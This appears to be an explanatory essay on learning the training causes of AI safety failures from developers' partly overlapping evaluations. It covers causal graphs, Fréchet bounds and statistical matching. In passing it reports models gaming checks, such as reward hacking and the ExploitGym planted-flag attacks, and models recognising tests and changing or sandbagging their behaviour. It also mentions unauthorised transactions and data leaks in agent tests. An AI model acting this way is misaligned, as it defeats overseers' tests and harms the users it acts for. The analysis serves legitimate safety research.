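# Finding the training causes of AI safety failures from developers' partly overlapping evaluations

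## What would it take to learn the cause of a safety failure from several developers' tests?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, test their models for unsafe behaviour. A test usually consists of dozens or hundreds of prompts or tasks, and its result is a rate or a score, such as the share of harmful requests that the model carried out. A safety failure is unwanted behaviour that such a test records. Each developer runs its own suite of tests, and these suites only partly overlap.

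A model's results on such tests depend heavily on how its developer made it. The model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, then goes through stages that shape its behavior. In one of these, reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores the model's attempts at a task, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers choose which text to include, how much reinforcement learning to do, and much else. A training factor is any feature of how a model was made that could have been different.

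A developer whose model fails a test wants to know which training factor to change. Its own records may not be enough, because one developer trains few models and trains them in similar ways. Several developers together have more models and more varied training methods, but they run different tests and disclose little about training.

### One row for each model

The data can be laid out as a spreadsheet, with a row for each trained model and a column for each training factor or test result. Each developer fills in some of the columns for its own models and leaves the others blank.

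Two hypothetical developers, A and B, both record how much reinforcement learning each model received (S) and how often it complies with harmful requests (F). Only A tests for reward hacking (R), which means gaming the training score. For example, a model asked to write a program might tamper with the checks that the program has to pass. Only B tests for sycophancy (Y), the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Neither company discloses another training factor (U), perhaps the share of text from some source.

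| | S: reinforcement learning | R: reward hacking | Y: sycophancy | F: harmful compliance | U: undisclosed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's models | recorded | recorded | blank | recorded | blank |
| B's models | recorded | blank | recorded | recorded | blank |

S and F are shared variables because more than one developer records them. R and F are co-measured because A has both for the same models, so A can directly compute how they are related. R and Y are not co-measured, since no row contains both. Testing more models with A's present suite would not produce such a row.

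Tillman, Danks and Glymour describe similar tables in *Integrating locally learned causal structures with overlapping variables*, using the example of American states, which report some of the same school test results and some of their own. The usual response, they write, is to stack the tables and fill in the blanks with statistical estimates. This is unreliable for finding causes, though it may be good enough for prediction. Someone who fills in sycophancy for A's models must assume a rule linking it to the columns A did record, and any relation between R and Y in the completed table then comes from that rule. Tillman and colleagues tested one method that revises its rule as it goes along, using data simulated from 100 random four-variable systems. It connected every variable to nearly every other, and larger samples did not fix this.

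### Predicting a failure and changing it

One test's results can predict another's well without showing what a developer should do. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a set of safety tests on up to 22 models from nine developers. One test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful multi-step task a model completes. Another uses forbidden requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Across 19 models, the two safety scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. (A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.) A buyer who knows a model's AgentHarm score can therefore guess its resistance to jailbreaks fairly well. But training a model to do better on AgentHarm might not make it harder to jailbreak. Wang and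 colleagues point out that both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the two scores may reflect one underlying tendency, and training aimed at one test might leave that tendency unchanged.

A factor can strongly predict an outcome without affecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a woman who has a potassium deficiency on a fifth of all days. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine; on other days each chance is 10%. Bananas have no effect on her migraines, yet the chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats one and 12% on days when she does not. If someone gave her a banana every day, whatever her condition, the chance of a migraine would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, the same as if someone took all her bananas away. Setting a variable from outside like this, regardless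 of what normally determines it, is called an intervention. A developer who changes a training factor is intervening, and so needs to know how likely the failure is when the factor is set this way, which can differ from how often the two occur together.

*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety scores and their standing on LMArena, a widely used ranking of general ability, and infers that making models more capable does not in itself make them safer. That may well be true, but a weak correlation across finished models is poor evidence for it, because the models come from developers who also differ in how much safety training they do. If the developers of the most capable models did less of it, the comparison could hide a real benefit of capability, and if they did more, it could hide a real harm.

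Observation is sometimes enough to learn what disturbing a complex system will do, though one reaction is to give up on observation entirely. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, opens with a saying attributed to George Box that one has to disturb the system to find out. Much of the book then works out when observation is enough, mainly by using a kind of diagram.

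### Causal graphs

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, or edges. An arrow from S to R means that S directly causes R, so changing S while holding the other variables in the graph fixed could change R. A's and B's tables come from an invented example in which reinforcement learning causes reward hacking, which causes sycophancy, which causes harmful compliance.

```
S → R → Y → F          U
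```

In the basic version of the example U affects none of the other four. Neither A nor B knows any of this.

Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables are in the diagram. Y is missing from A's table, so the correct graph for A's columns is S → R → F, with R as a direct cause of harmful compliance. The correct graph for B's columns is S → Y → F. The two graphs are compatible because both come from a single larger graph. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2024) compares graphs learned from different subsets of variables and explicitly assumes that one causal model generated all the data. That assumption would fail if reward hacking led to sycophancy in A's models but not in B's.

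Three variables can be connected in a row in three ways, and the differences between these arrangements make it possible to learn about causes without experiments.

| Structure | Diagram | Are the two outer variables related? | And among models with the same value of the middle one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | S → R → F | yes | no |
| Fork | R ← S → F | yes | no |
| Collider | S → F ← U | no | yes |

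In the chain, models with more reinforcement learning (S) comply with more harmful requests (F). But among models with the same rate of reward hacking (R), the amount of reinforcement learning gives no further information about harmful compliance (R screens off S from F). In the fork, reinforcement learning raises reward hacking and harmful compliance separately. Among models with the same amount of reinforcement learning, the rate of reward hacking therefore gives no further information about harmful compliance (S screens off R from F).

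Controlling for a collider, a variable that two factors both affect, can instead create a relation between those factors. Suppose that S and U both raise harmful compliance and that developers set them independently. Among models with the same high rate of compliance, one with low S (little reinforcement learning) probably had high U, so S and U are related within that group. An analyst who studies only models with high failure rates can accidentally create such a relation.

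Screening off is something an analyst can check by arithmetic. For three scores X, M and Z with straight-line relations, the correlation between X and Z that remains once M is held fixed is

```
(r_XZ − r_XM · r_MZ) / √((1 − r_XM²)(1 − r_MZ²))
```

where r_XZ is the plain correlation between X and Z, and so on. If X and M correlate at 0.8 and M and Z at 0.5, then M screens off X from Z exactly when X and Z correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Had they correlated at 0.6, the remainder would be about 0.38, and the analyst would have to look for another connection between them.

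Inferring causal arrows from such results requires a further assumption, called faithfulness, that every independence in the data comes from the causal graph and none from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose that a unit of extra reinforcement learning directly raises harmful compliance by 0.3. It also improves the model's recognition of harmful requests by 0.6, and each unit of recognition lowers compliance by 0.5. The indirect effect is −0.3, so the total is zero, and S looks irrelevant to F although it affects F in two ways. *Graphical Causal Models*, an online notebook, likens such a case to "an elaborate conspiracy" that almost any change would destroy. Spirtes and colleagues proved that in linear systems, effect sizes that cancel exactly are a vanishingly small part of all those possible.

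This is more reassuring about natural systems than about engineered ones, because developers can make effects cancel on purpose. A developer who sees harmful compliance rise with reinforcement learning, and adds refusal training until the rate is back at its target, has done this. And when there are few models, effects that nearly cancel look the same as effects that cancel exactly.

Another difficulty is a hidden common cause, an unrecorded variable that influences two recorded ones. If U raised both reward hacking and harmful compliance, A would find the two related even if neither affected the other. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in test results for more than 1,500 models, using six ability tests from a public leaderboard of open models. Most of the models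 were adapted from a smaller number of base models, and Jin and colleagues treated the base model as a common cause of all the scores. After controlling for it, they inferred a causal chain from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematics. They could do this only because they could identify the base model, which they did for 3,360 of the leaderboard's 4,576 models. They note that details such as the mixture of training data are often proprietary.

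Even with every variable recorded, independences may not settle the directions of the arrows. The chain S → R → F, the reversed chain S ← R ← F and the fork S ← R → F all imply that S and F are related until R is held fixed. Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class, and tests of independence can't distinguish between them. Other knowledge sometimes can. For example, a developer fixes the amount of reinforcement learning before anyone tests the finished model, so no test result causes S. If there are also no hidden common causes, only S → R → F is left. Timing can't show whether reward hacking causes sycophancy or the reverse, since both are properties of the same finished model.

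Hidden common causes make equivalence classes larger. A partial ancestral graph, or PAG, summarises such a class in one diagram and marks which directions are settled. Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026), in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, list the four kinds of edge:

```
V  → W     V causes W
V ↔  W     neither causes the other; a hidden common cause affects both
V o→ W     V causes W, or a hidden common cause affects both
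V o–o W    either may cause the other, or a hidden common cause affects both
```

In the third case, both may be true. Without the point about timing, A's table would give the PAG S o–o R o–o F, which leaves the direction of both edges open.

Some patterns are more informative and can even reveal a common cause that nobody recorded. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) give a four-variable example in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* that also applies to safety tests. Let M and N be two failures that are related to each other, and P and Q two unrelated training factors. P is related to M but not to N, and Q is related to N but not to M. Since P and N are unrelated until M is held fixed, M must be a collider between them, which puts an arrowhead at M on the edge between M and N. The same reasoning with Q and M puts an arrowhead at N. Arrowheads at both ends mean that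 neither failure causes the other and that the two share an unrecorded cause.

```
P o→ M ↔ N ←o Q
```

So neither failure causes the other, and something unrecorded affects both. This inference requires M and N to be measured together, whereas R and Y are not measured together.

### Unlimited data and few models

A table may fail to determine a causal graph because it contains too little data, or because even unlimited data of the same kind would fit more than one graph. The economist Tjalling Koopmans separated these problems in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949). He divided inference into two steps, first from the observations to the probability distribution behind them, then from that distribution to the structure that produced it. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, frames the second step as the question of what one could conclude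 from a sample of unlimited size. A causal effect or an arrow is identified if the assumptions and unlimited data of the given kind together determine it uniquely. If an arrow's direction differs between members of an equivalence class, independences cannot identify that direction, however many models are tested.

Estimation is difficult because safety test data have few rows, one for each model. When Wang and colleagues had results for seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between AgentHarm safety and the ability to recognise harmless agent behaviour as harmless, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew sets of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving out a single developer could still move the 18-model figure as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39. Testing each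 model on more prompts would make its scores more precise but would not add rows.

Most of the theory of causal graphs is about identification, which concerns what could be learned from unlimited data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly sets aside the problem of finite samples. According to Glymour and colleagues, searches that rely on faithfulness and independence tests approach the right answer as data accumulate, but generally give no probability of error for a given sample size. An analyst with 20 models may therefore get a graph without being able to say how likely it is to be wrong. Faller and colleagues report that researchers have mostly evaluated these methods on simulated data, and consider scepticism about how they perform on real data justified.

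More models of the same kind help with estimation, but solving an identification problem requires either a different kind of data, such as results from a few models evaluated on both A's test and B's, or a stronger assumption.

### Three questions for the two developers

Suppose that A and B pool their tables and want to reduce harmful compliance. They would need to know whether reward hacking and sycophancy are related. In the invented truth they are, and a strong relation could mean that the two companies have been studying the same problem under different names. But A and B can't see the relation, because no row of their pooled table includes both.

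If reward hacking and sycophancy are related, their order determines whether removing reward hacking would also reduce sycophancy. In the true graph, reward hacking comes first, so a developer that removed it with a targeted change would reduce both sycophancy and harmful compliance. If the order were S → Y → R → F, the same change would still reduce harmful compliance but would not affect sycophancy.

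U does not matter in the true graph. But if U raised both reward hacking and sycophancy, with no arrow between them, the two rates would still rise and fall together across models, and reducing either failure would not reduce the other. The factor to change would then be U, which is in neither company's table.

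## What do developers publish, and how much of it overlaps?

In the invented table for developers A and B, four of the ten cells are blank. A real table with a row for every publicly tested model and a column for every published test would be nearly all blank. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembles a large part of that table, with about 102,000 results from 30 organisations for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests with set tasks and set scoring methods. Safety is only one category of benchmark in the collection, which also includes others such as mathematics and programming.

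These results fill 49,865 of the nearly 3.7 million possible model-benchmark pairs, or about 1.4%. The average model has results on fewer than nine benchmarks. If each model had results on nine benchmarks picked at random, any two benchmarks would share about one model on average, far too few to compute a correlation. In practice, the six ability tests that Jin and colleagues used have been measured together thousands of times, while many other pairs of benchmarks presumably never have.

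### Who reported what

A and B share the harmful-compliance column but have no cell in common. A shared cell would require both to test the same model on the same benchmark, which is rare. In the data that Reuel and colleagues collected, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have only one reporter, and roughly 900 have more than one. An analyst can relate two variables with one reliable figure per cell, but without any double reports it is hard to check that A and B measured the same quantity.

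Organisations that scored the same model on the same metric often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of such results, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. That is only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporter, perhaps because most of those pairs had no matching metric to compare. The threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling error, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance. Others come from differences in how organisations run and score a test.

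The reports rarely contain enough detail to find out which. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing from 93.9%, and the maximum answer length from 95.6%. No result on an agent benchmark came with the evaluation's plan and limits. For the 180 pairs where both the model's developer and an outside evaluator had reported results, the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave none. Suppose that A allows its models much longer answers than B does, and that longer answers leave more room for harmful detail. A gap between the two companies' compliance rates could then come from this setting rather than from training.

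Developers were the only source for 0.8% of the reporting on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones. The safety figure is probably too low, because the collection consists mainly of results on named benchmarks and would leave out most safety tests that developers wrote for themselves and never released.

### A common format for results

Reuel and colleagues got most of these results from *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a file format and public repository that stores each evaluation as one structured record. The record holds the score, the metric, who ran the evaluation (the developer, an outsider or both together), and settings such as the temperature, maximum answer length and prompt template. Converters translate results from leaderboards and common testing software into this format. By June 2026 the repository covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.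 One model can appear under several names, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and analysts have to merge these themselves, as Reuel and colleagues did. Unmerged names split one model's results across separate rows, which may remove the overlap that the analysis needs.

Columns need the same care. MATH is a family of tests, so "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" doesn't identify a single cell. Reuel and colleagues trace this score to the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500, which the company Artificial Analysis ran and scored for accuracy. Another organisation's MATH score may belong in a different column.

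A record can optionally include the model's output on each test item. These outputs are more useful than the average score, because an analyst can compute the average from them but not the reverse. Suppose developer A's harmful-compliance test has 200 requests and developer B uses only 120 of them. A's model complies with 30 requests (15%) and B's with 12 (10%), so A's looks less safe. The item records might show that 18 of A's 30 failures were on the 80 requests B left out, which would mean both models complied with 12 of the 120 shared requests.

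Item records also help to show whether a difference between two averages is real. Suppose two models get the same 200 requests, and one complies with 30 (15%) and the other with 40 (20%). If the second model complied with the same 30 and ten more, the models differ on ten requests, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. If they complied with entirely different requests, they differ on 70, split 30 to 40, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 28% of the time.

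However, item records do not put reward hacking and sycophancy in the same row, and a model with 200 items still provides only one row.

### Safety tests in recent system cards

Developers describe their own safety tests in system cards, reports that accompany the release of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared in September, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. OpenAI and Anthropic cover many of the same topics, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, mental health and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). Google's report has sections on weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, and whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms.

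Evaluations on the same topic can measure different things. OpenAI and Anthropic both measure what could be called harmful compliance, but they use different requests and different rules for what counts as harm. One of OpenAI's main tests of harmful requests uses difficult conversations from its own products, built around cases that its existing models handled badly, and counts a response as safe if OpenAI's policies allow it. Anthropic's standard tests cover Anthropic's usage policy.

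Some tests would be difficult for other developers to run because they require access to the model's internals. One is Anthropic's automated audit, which uses readings from inside the model to judge whether it treats a situation as a test and changes its behaviour accordingly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

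| Test | Developer | Who could run it | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (health questions for clinicians) | OpenAI | anyone; the test is public | 64.7 out of 100, adjusted for length |
| Prompt injection attacks from Gray Swan, an outside company | OpenAI | Gray Swan | estimated 8.5% success over 15 attempts |
| ExploitGym with a planted shortcut | OpenAI | the benchmark is academic; the shortcut is OpenAI's own | model never attacked the shortcut |
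| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work | OpenAI | OpenAI | 3.4% |
| Single harmful requests | Anthropic | Anthropic | "slightly lower" harmless rate than Claude Opus 5; no figure in the summary |
| Conversations about tracking and surveillance | Anthropic | Anthropic | worse than before; no figure in the summary |
| Awareness of being tested | cheema, on Anthropic's audit | Anthropic | 43% of transcripts |

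The ExploitGym result is close to the reward hacking in the invented example. ExploitGym is a benchmark in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI selected some of the hardest problems and hid a second flag in the equipment that runs the test, where a well-behaved model should not go. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, made a substantial attack on this second target 55.4% of the time at maximum reasoning effort. A developer that runs ordinary ExploitGym instead records how many problems its model solves, so two results labeled ExploitGym can measure different things.

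Anthropic's summaries mostly compare a model with earlier Claude models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than other recent Claude models did. Such comparisons rank Claude models against each other, but they don't show whether a Claude model does better or worse than GPT-6 Astra.

In a few cases, developers publish enough figures to calculate how closely two failures are related. In OpenAI's office-work results for GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the rates of unauthorised transactions were 33.5%, 24.6%, 38.0% and 6.8%, and the rates of leaking data were 15.4%, 9.6%, 14.1% and 4.3%, respectively. The correlation between the two rates is 0.97, but there are only four models, and much of the correlation comes from the gap between Astra and the other three. OpenAI describes changes to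 Astra's training that range from the composition of the initial training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Any of these changes, or several together, could have lowered both rates.

Even results in a single card may not belong in the same row, because the tested versions of a model can differ in training or safeguards. OpenAI ran most of its tests without the safeguards used in its products, while Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards. Anthropic used a variant of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign.

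The entries also change over time. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first tested, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and test items have changed. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which kept their names. Some columns also stop being informative, because once every model scores close to 100%, there is almost no variation left to relate to anything else. OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly mastered them, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on one that OpenAI kept.

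Developers can have scores on far more benchmarks than the public table shows. Anthropic gave METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, scores on 212 benchmarks for Claude Mythos 5.1, about 25 times as many as the average model has in the Evaluation Cards collection. METR used them to assess how well the model could do AI research, so the benchmarks may include few safety tests. A developer with this many scores for each of its models could still look for screening off among many variables. But it could not look for relations with a test that only a competitor runs, unless the two companies tested each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did on a small scale in 2025.

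### Training factors

There is much less public information about training. Apart from test results, Reuel and colleagues could add little about each model except details such as its release date, its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and whether its developer lets others download it. Of these, only the number of parameters counts as a training factor here, and developers often keep it secret.

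*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and apparently latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, and training data and computing power were among the areas where companies disclosed least. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This overlap matters for causal questions because a model that has seen a test during training may do well on it without behaving any better elsewhere.

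The fall in the mean score overstates how much companies cut back their disclosures, because Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators and added companies they had not scored before. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also mentions stricter standards for several indicators. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the amount of computation used to build its model (6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations), but it gave no such figure in 2025.

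Disclosure also varies widely between companies. IBM scored 95, and IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs together averaged 78. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. So the models with the most training information are mostly not the ones in the system cards above. The scores are also for older models, since Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3.

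For a current model, one of the more detailed documents is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a kind of disclosure that European law now requires. Together with the description of training in the system card, it gives the following picture. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.)

| Form of disclosure | Training factors for GPT-6 Astra |
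|---|---|
| Number, as a broad band | text (more than 10 trillion tokens); images (more than 1 billion); audio and video (more than 1 million hours each) |
| Date | web crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026; some other data up to 6 August 2026 |
| Yes or no, without an amount | modified version of an earlier model (no); data from users of ChatGPT and Codex (yes); AI-generated data (yes, partly from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6) |
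| Prose | kinds of sources; filtering; use of reinforcement learning; training on OpenAI's rules of conduct; training against prompt injection; penalties for cheating |
| Nothing | amount of reinforcement learning; computing power; number of parameters; share of each data source |

The bands are too wide to be of much use. The top band for text has no upper limit, so a model trained on 12 trillion tokens and one trained on 60 trillion would have the same entry. The prose also gives too little detail. OpenAI reports that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, which is plausibly one reason GPT-6 Astra left the planted flag alone. To estimate the penalties' effect, an analyst would need to know how large they were and how often they applied, both for this model and for others with different penalties.

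The entry on earlier models shows that GPT-6 Astra shares no base model with earlier releases. A shared base model was the common cause that Jin and colleagues had to control for. GPT-6 Astra is still not independent of earlier models, because part of its training data came from three of them.

Descriptions of training also vary little from one release to the next. Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) found no meaningful difference between the training section of Anthropic's November card and those of previous cards. Google describes training in about a page. OpenAI's summary applies to GPT-6 Astra and to all later releases in that model's lifecycle, so several versions could have different safety results but identical entries for their training data, and those entries couldn't explain why the results differ.

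In the invented example, A and B both record the amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI presumably has this figure for GPT-6 Astra but hasn't published it, so an outside researcher has to leave that cell blank. If A and B published no more about training than OpenAI does, their public tables would share only harmful compliance, and neither would include a training factor that a developer could change.

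## What can be said about two variables that were never measured on the same models?

Suppose A and B exchange their full tables, and both have tested so many similar models that chance no longer matters. They would know exactly how reward hacking (R) and sycophancy (Y) each relate to harmful compliance (F). They still wouldn't know how reward hacking relates to sycophancy, because many different populations of models would produce the same two tables.

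The marginal problem is to find the complete distributions that fit a set of partial tables. D'Orazio, Di Zio and Scanu (2006), in *Statistical Matching for Categorical Data*, call each solution a possible "world". They explain that even perfect knowledge of both tables can't identify the true world unless the shared variable exactly predicts one of the others. (Gresele, Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, pose a version of the problem for causal models.) A and B can still work out how far the possible worlds differ.

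### Two yes/no results

The simplest case is two pass/fail tests. If 60% of models fail A's reward hacking test and 70% fail B's sycophancy test, the share that would fail both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

| | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both failures | 30% | 60% |
| Reward hacking only | 30% | 0% |
| Sycophancy only | 40% | 10% |
| Neither | 0% | 30% |

In the left-hand world, half of the reward hackers and all of the other models are sycophantic. In the right-hand world, all of the reward hackers and a quarter of the other models are sycophantic. A and B would see the same two percentages in both worlds.

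These limits are the Fréchet bounds. If the two shares are p and q, then

```
max(0, p + q − 1)  ≤  share with both  ≤  min(p, q)
```

The overlap can't exceed the smaller share, and if the two shares add up to more than 100%, the overlap is at least the excess. The range between these limits can be wide. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, calculated it for Americans with credit-card debt and Americans with a car loan, using a survey that asked the same people about both. The two separate shares allowed an overlap from 0 to 40.6%, and the actual overlap was 28.0%.

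A shared variable can narrow the range. Suppose that half of all models have high harmful compliance. Among these, A finds that 90% reward hack and B finds that 80% are sycophantic, so between 70% and 80% do both. Among the other half, the figures are 30% and 60%, so between 0% and 30% do both. Averaging the two halves gives an overall range of 35% to 55%, down from 30% to 60%. Although nobody has tested any model for both, at least a tenth of the high-compliance models must reward hack without being sycophantic, which rules out the right-hand world in the table.

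Three yes/no variables have eight possible combinations of results. To calculate how common each combination is, we need only two numbers beyond the two tables: how often the variables that were never measured together are both "yes" when the shared variable is "yes", and how often they are both "yes" when it is "no". *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) uses constraints of this kind in fairness testing to find every distribution that fits both a bank's table and a public one.

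Knowing that some combinations are impossible would help further. D'Orazio and colleagues give the example of a census office, which can rule out people who are both ten years old and married. One impossible combination of reward hacking and sycophancy in each half would be enough to determine both missing numbers. But such combinations are hard to think of for safety tests, since a model can game its training score with or without flattering its users.

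The pattern of missing results may also help. In an example about three generations' incomes, *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) lowers the upper limit on persistence in the poorest fifth from 20% to 11.25%, even though no two incomes are observed together. The calculation requires each variable's distribution in the whole population, which for AI models would include the results that developers leave out.

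### Two scores

Most safety results are rates, so A and B would probably compare correlations instead. In the invented example, R and F correlate at 0.56 in A's table, and Y and F correlate at 0.70 in B's. The formula used earlier to check for screening off gives the correlation between R and Y that remains once F is held fixed. Like any correlation, it must lie between −1 and 1:

```
−1  ≤  (r_RY − r_RF · r_YF) / √((1 − r_RF²)(1 − r_YF²))  ≤  1
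```

Rearranging this gives the limits on the unknown correlation:

```
r_RY = r_RF · r_YF ± √((1 − r_RF²)(1 − r_YF²))
     = 0.56 × 0.70 ± √((1 − 0.3136)(1 − 0.49))
     = 0.392 ± 0.592
     → from −0.20 to 0.98
```

Every value in this range is consistent with both tables. The true correlation is 0.80, but A and B don't rule out zero or even a weak negative correlation.

They also share the amount of reinforcement learning (S), which correlates at 0.50 with R, 0.40 with Y and 0.28 with F. To use it, they can apply the same formulas among models with equal S and then convert the result back:

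```
With S held fixed:
  R and F:  (0.56 − 0.50 × 0.28) / √((1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.0784)) = 0.5052
  Y and F:  (0.70 − 0.40 × 0.28) / √((1 − 0.16)(1 − 0.0784)) = 0.6683
  R and Y:  0.5052 × 0.6683 ± √((1 − 0.5052²)(1 − 0.6683²))
            = 0.338 ± 0.642  → from −0.304 to 0.980

Without holding S fixed:
  r_RY = 0.50 × 0.40 + √((1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.16)) × (−0.304 to 0.980)
       → from −0.04 to 0.98
```

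Adding the second shared variable raises the lower limit from −0.20 to −0.04 and barely changes the upper one. Without further assumptions, A and B still can't be sure that the two failures are related, let alone which comes first.

The width of the range depends on how well the shared variables predict the unshared ones. S and F together leave 56% of the variation in R and 46% of the variation in Y unexplained, so the range extends √(0.56 × 0.46) ≈ 0.51 either side of its midpoint. The range can be wide even when the known correlations are strong. *Data Fusion* (Rässler, 2004) gives an example in which a single shared variable has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two unshared ones, and the unknown correlation can still be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. With one shared variable, the sign is certain only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1. For F they add up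 to 0.80, so F alone does not settle the sign.

Real safety tests can pass this check, though narrowly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Two of these, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, measure refusal of harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard measures willingness to answer harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on either refusal benchmark tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations of −0.67 and −0.77. Suppose that one developer had run HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, and another had run SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The squares of the two correlations add up to 1.04, so the developers could infer that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are positively correlated, but they could only place the correlation between about 0.04 and 0.99, and the measured value was 0.89.

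### Filling in the blanks

A range from −0.04 to 0.98 is awkward to work with, and statisticians have long had ways to produce a single figure. One is statistical matching, which combines datasets about different people or things by pairing similar records. Market researchers use it to link surveys of what people buy with surveys of what they watch. Here, A would fill in its sycophancy column by giving each of its models the sycophancy rate of whichever of B's models has the most similar S and F.

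But B chose the model that supplies the copied rate only for its S and F, so the rate contains no information about the reward hacking of A's model beyond what S and F already give. In the completed table, R and Y are therefore independent given S and F. Matching is right only if this is also true of the real models, which is the conditional-independence assumption.

In the invented example, the assumption gives a correlation of 0.47, the midpoint of the range, instead of 0.80. For HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, where the measured correlation is 0.89, it would have given 0.52. When Wu and Xiao used investment ownership as the shared variable, the same assumption put the overlap between credit-card debt and car loans at 21.2%, but the true figure was 28.0%.

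Rässler tested matching on simulated data with two shared variables. Each of 200 runs split 5,000 records into two files, and Rässler repeated the exercise with different true correlations between two variables that never appeared in the same file.

| True correlation | Average correlation after matching | Runs in which the 95% interval contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.58 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0% |
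| 0.583 | 0.58 | 97% |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 76.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.58 | 0% |

Matching gave 0.58 every time because conditional independence implied that value in this set-up. The intervals were only about 0.06 wide, so an analyst would have had no warning that the answer was wrong.

For causal questions, this is worse than an inaccurate correlation. If R and Y are independent given S and F, then under faithfulness there is no arrow between them. An analyst who matched the tables would therefore have ruled out that arrow before searching for a causal graph. The search would lead them to conclude that reward hacking doesn't directly cause sycophancy, even though it does in the true graph.

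Multiple imputation is more honest about the gap. The analyst fills in the blanks several times, with some random variation, and looks at how much the results differ. The analyst can also try different values for the correlation between R and Y that remains once the shared variables are held fixed. In A and B's case, each choice leads to a different answer:

| Assumed remaining correlation | Resulting correlation between R and Y |
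|---|---|
| −1 | −0.04 |
| −0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0 (conditional independence) | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.65 (the truth) | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.98 |

Rässler's imputation method recovered the true correlations almost exactly, including 0.40 and 0.80, but only because Rässler had supplied the right remaining correlation each time. As Rässler points out, the data do not change what a statistician believes about that quantity, so the answer about R and Y depends on the value supplied.

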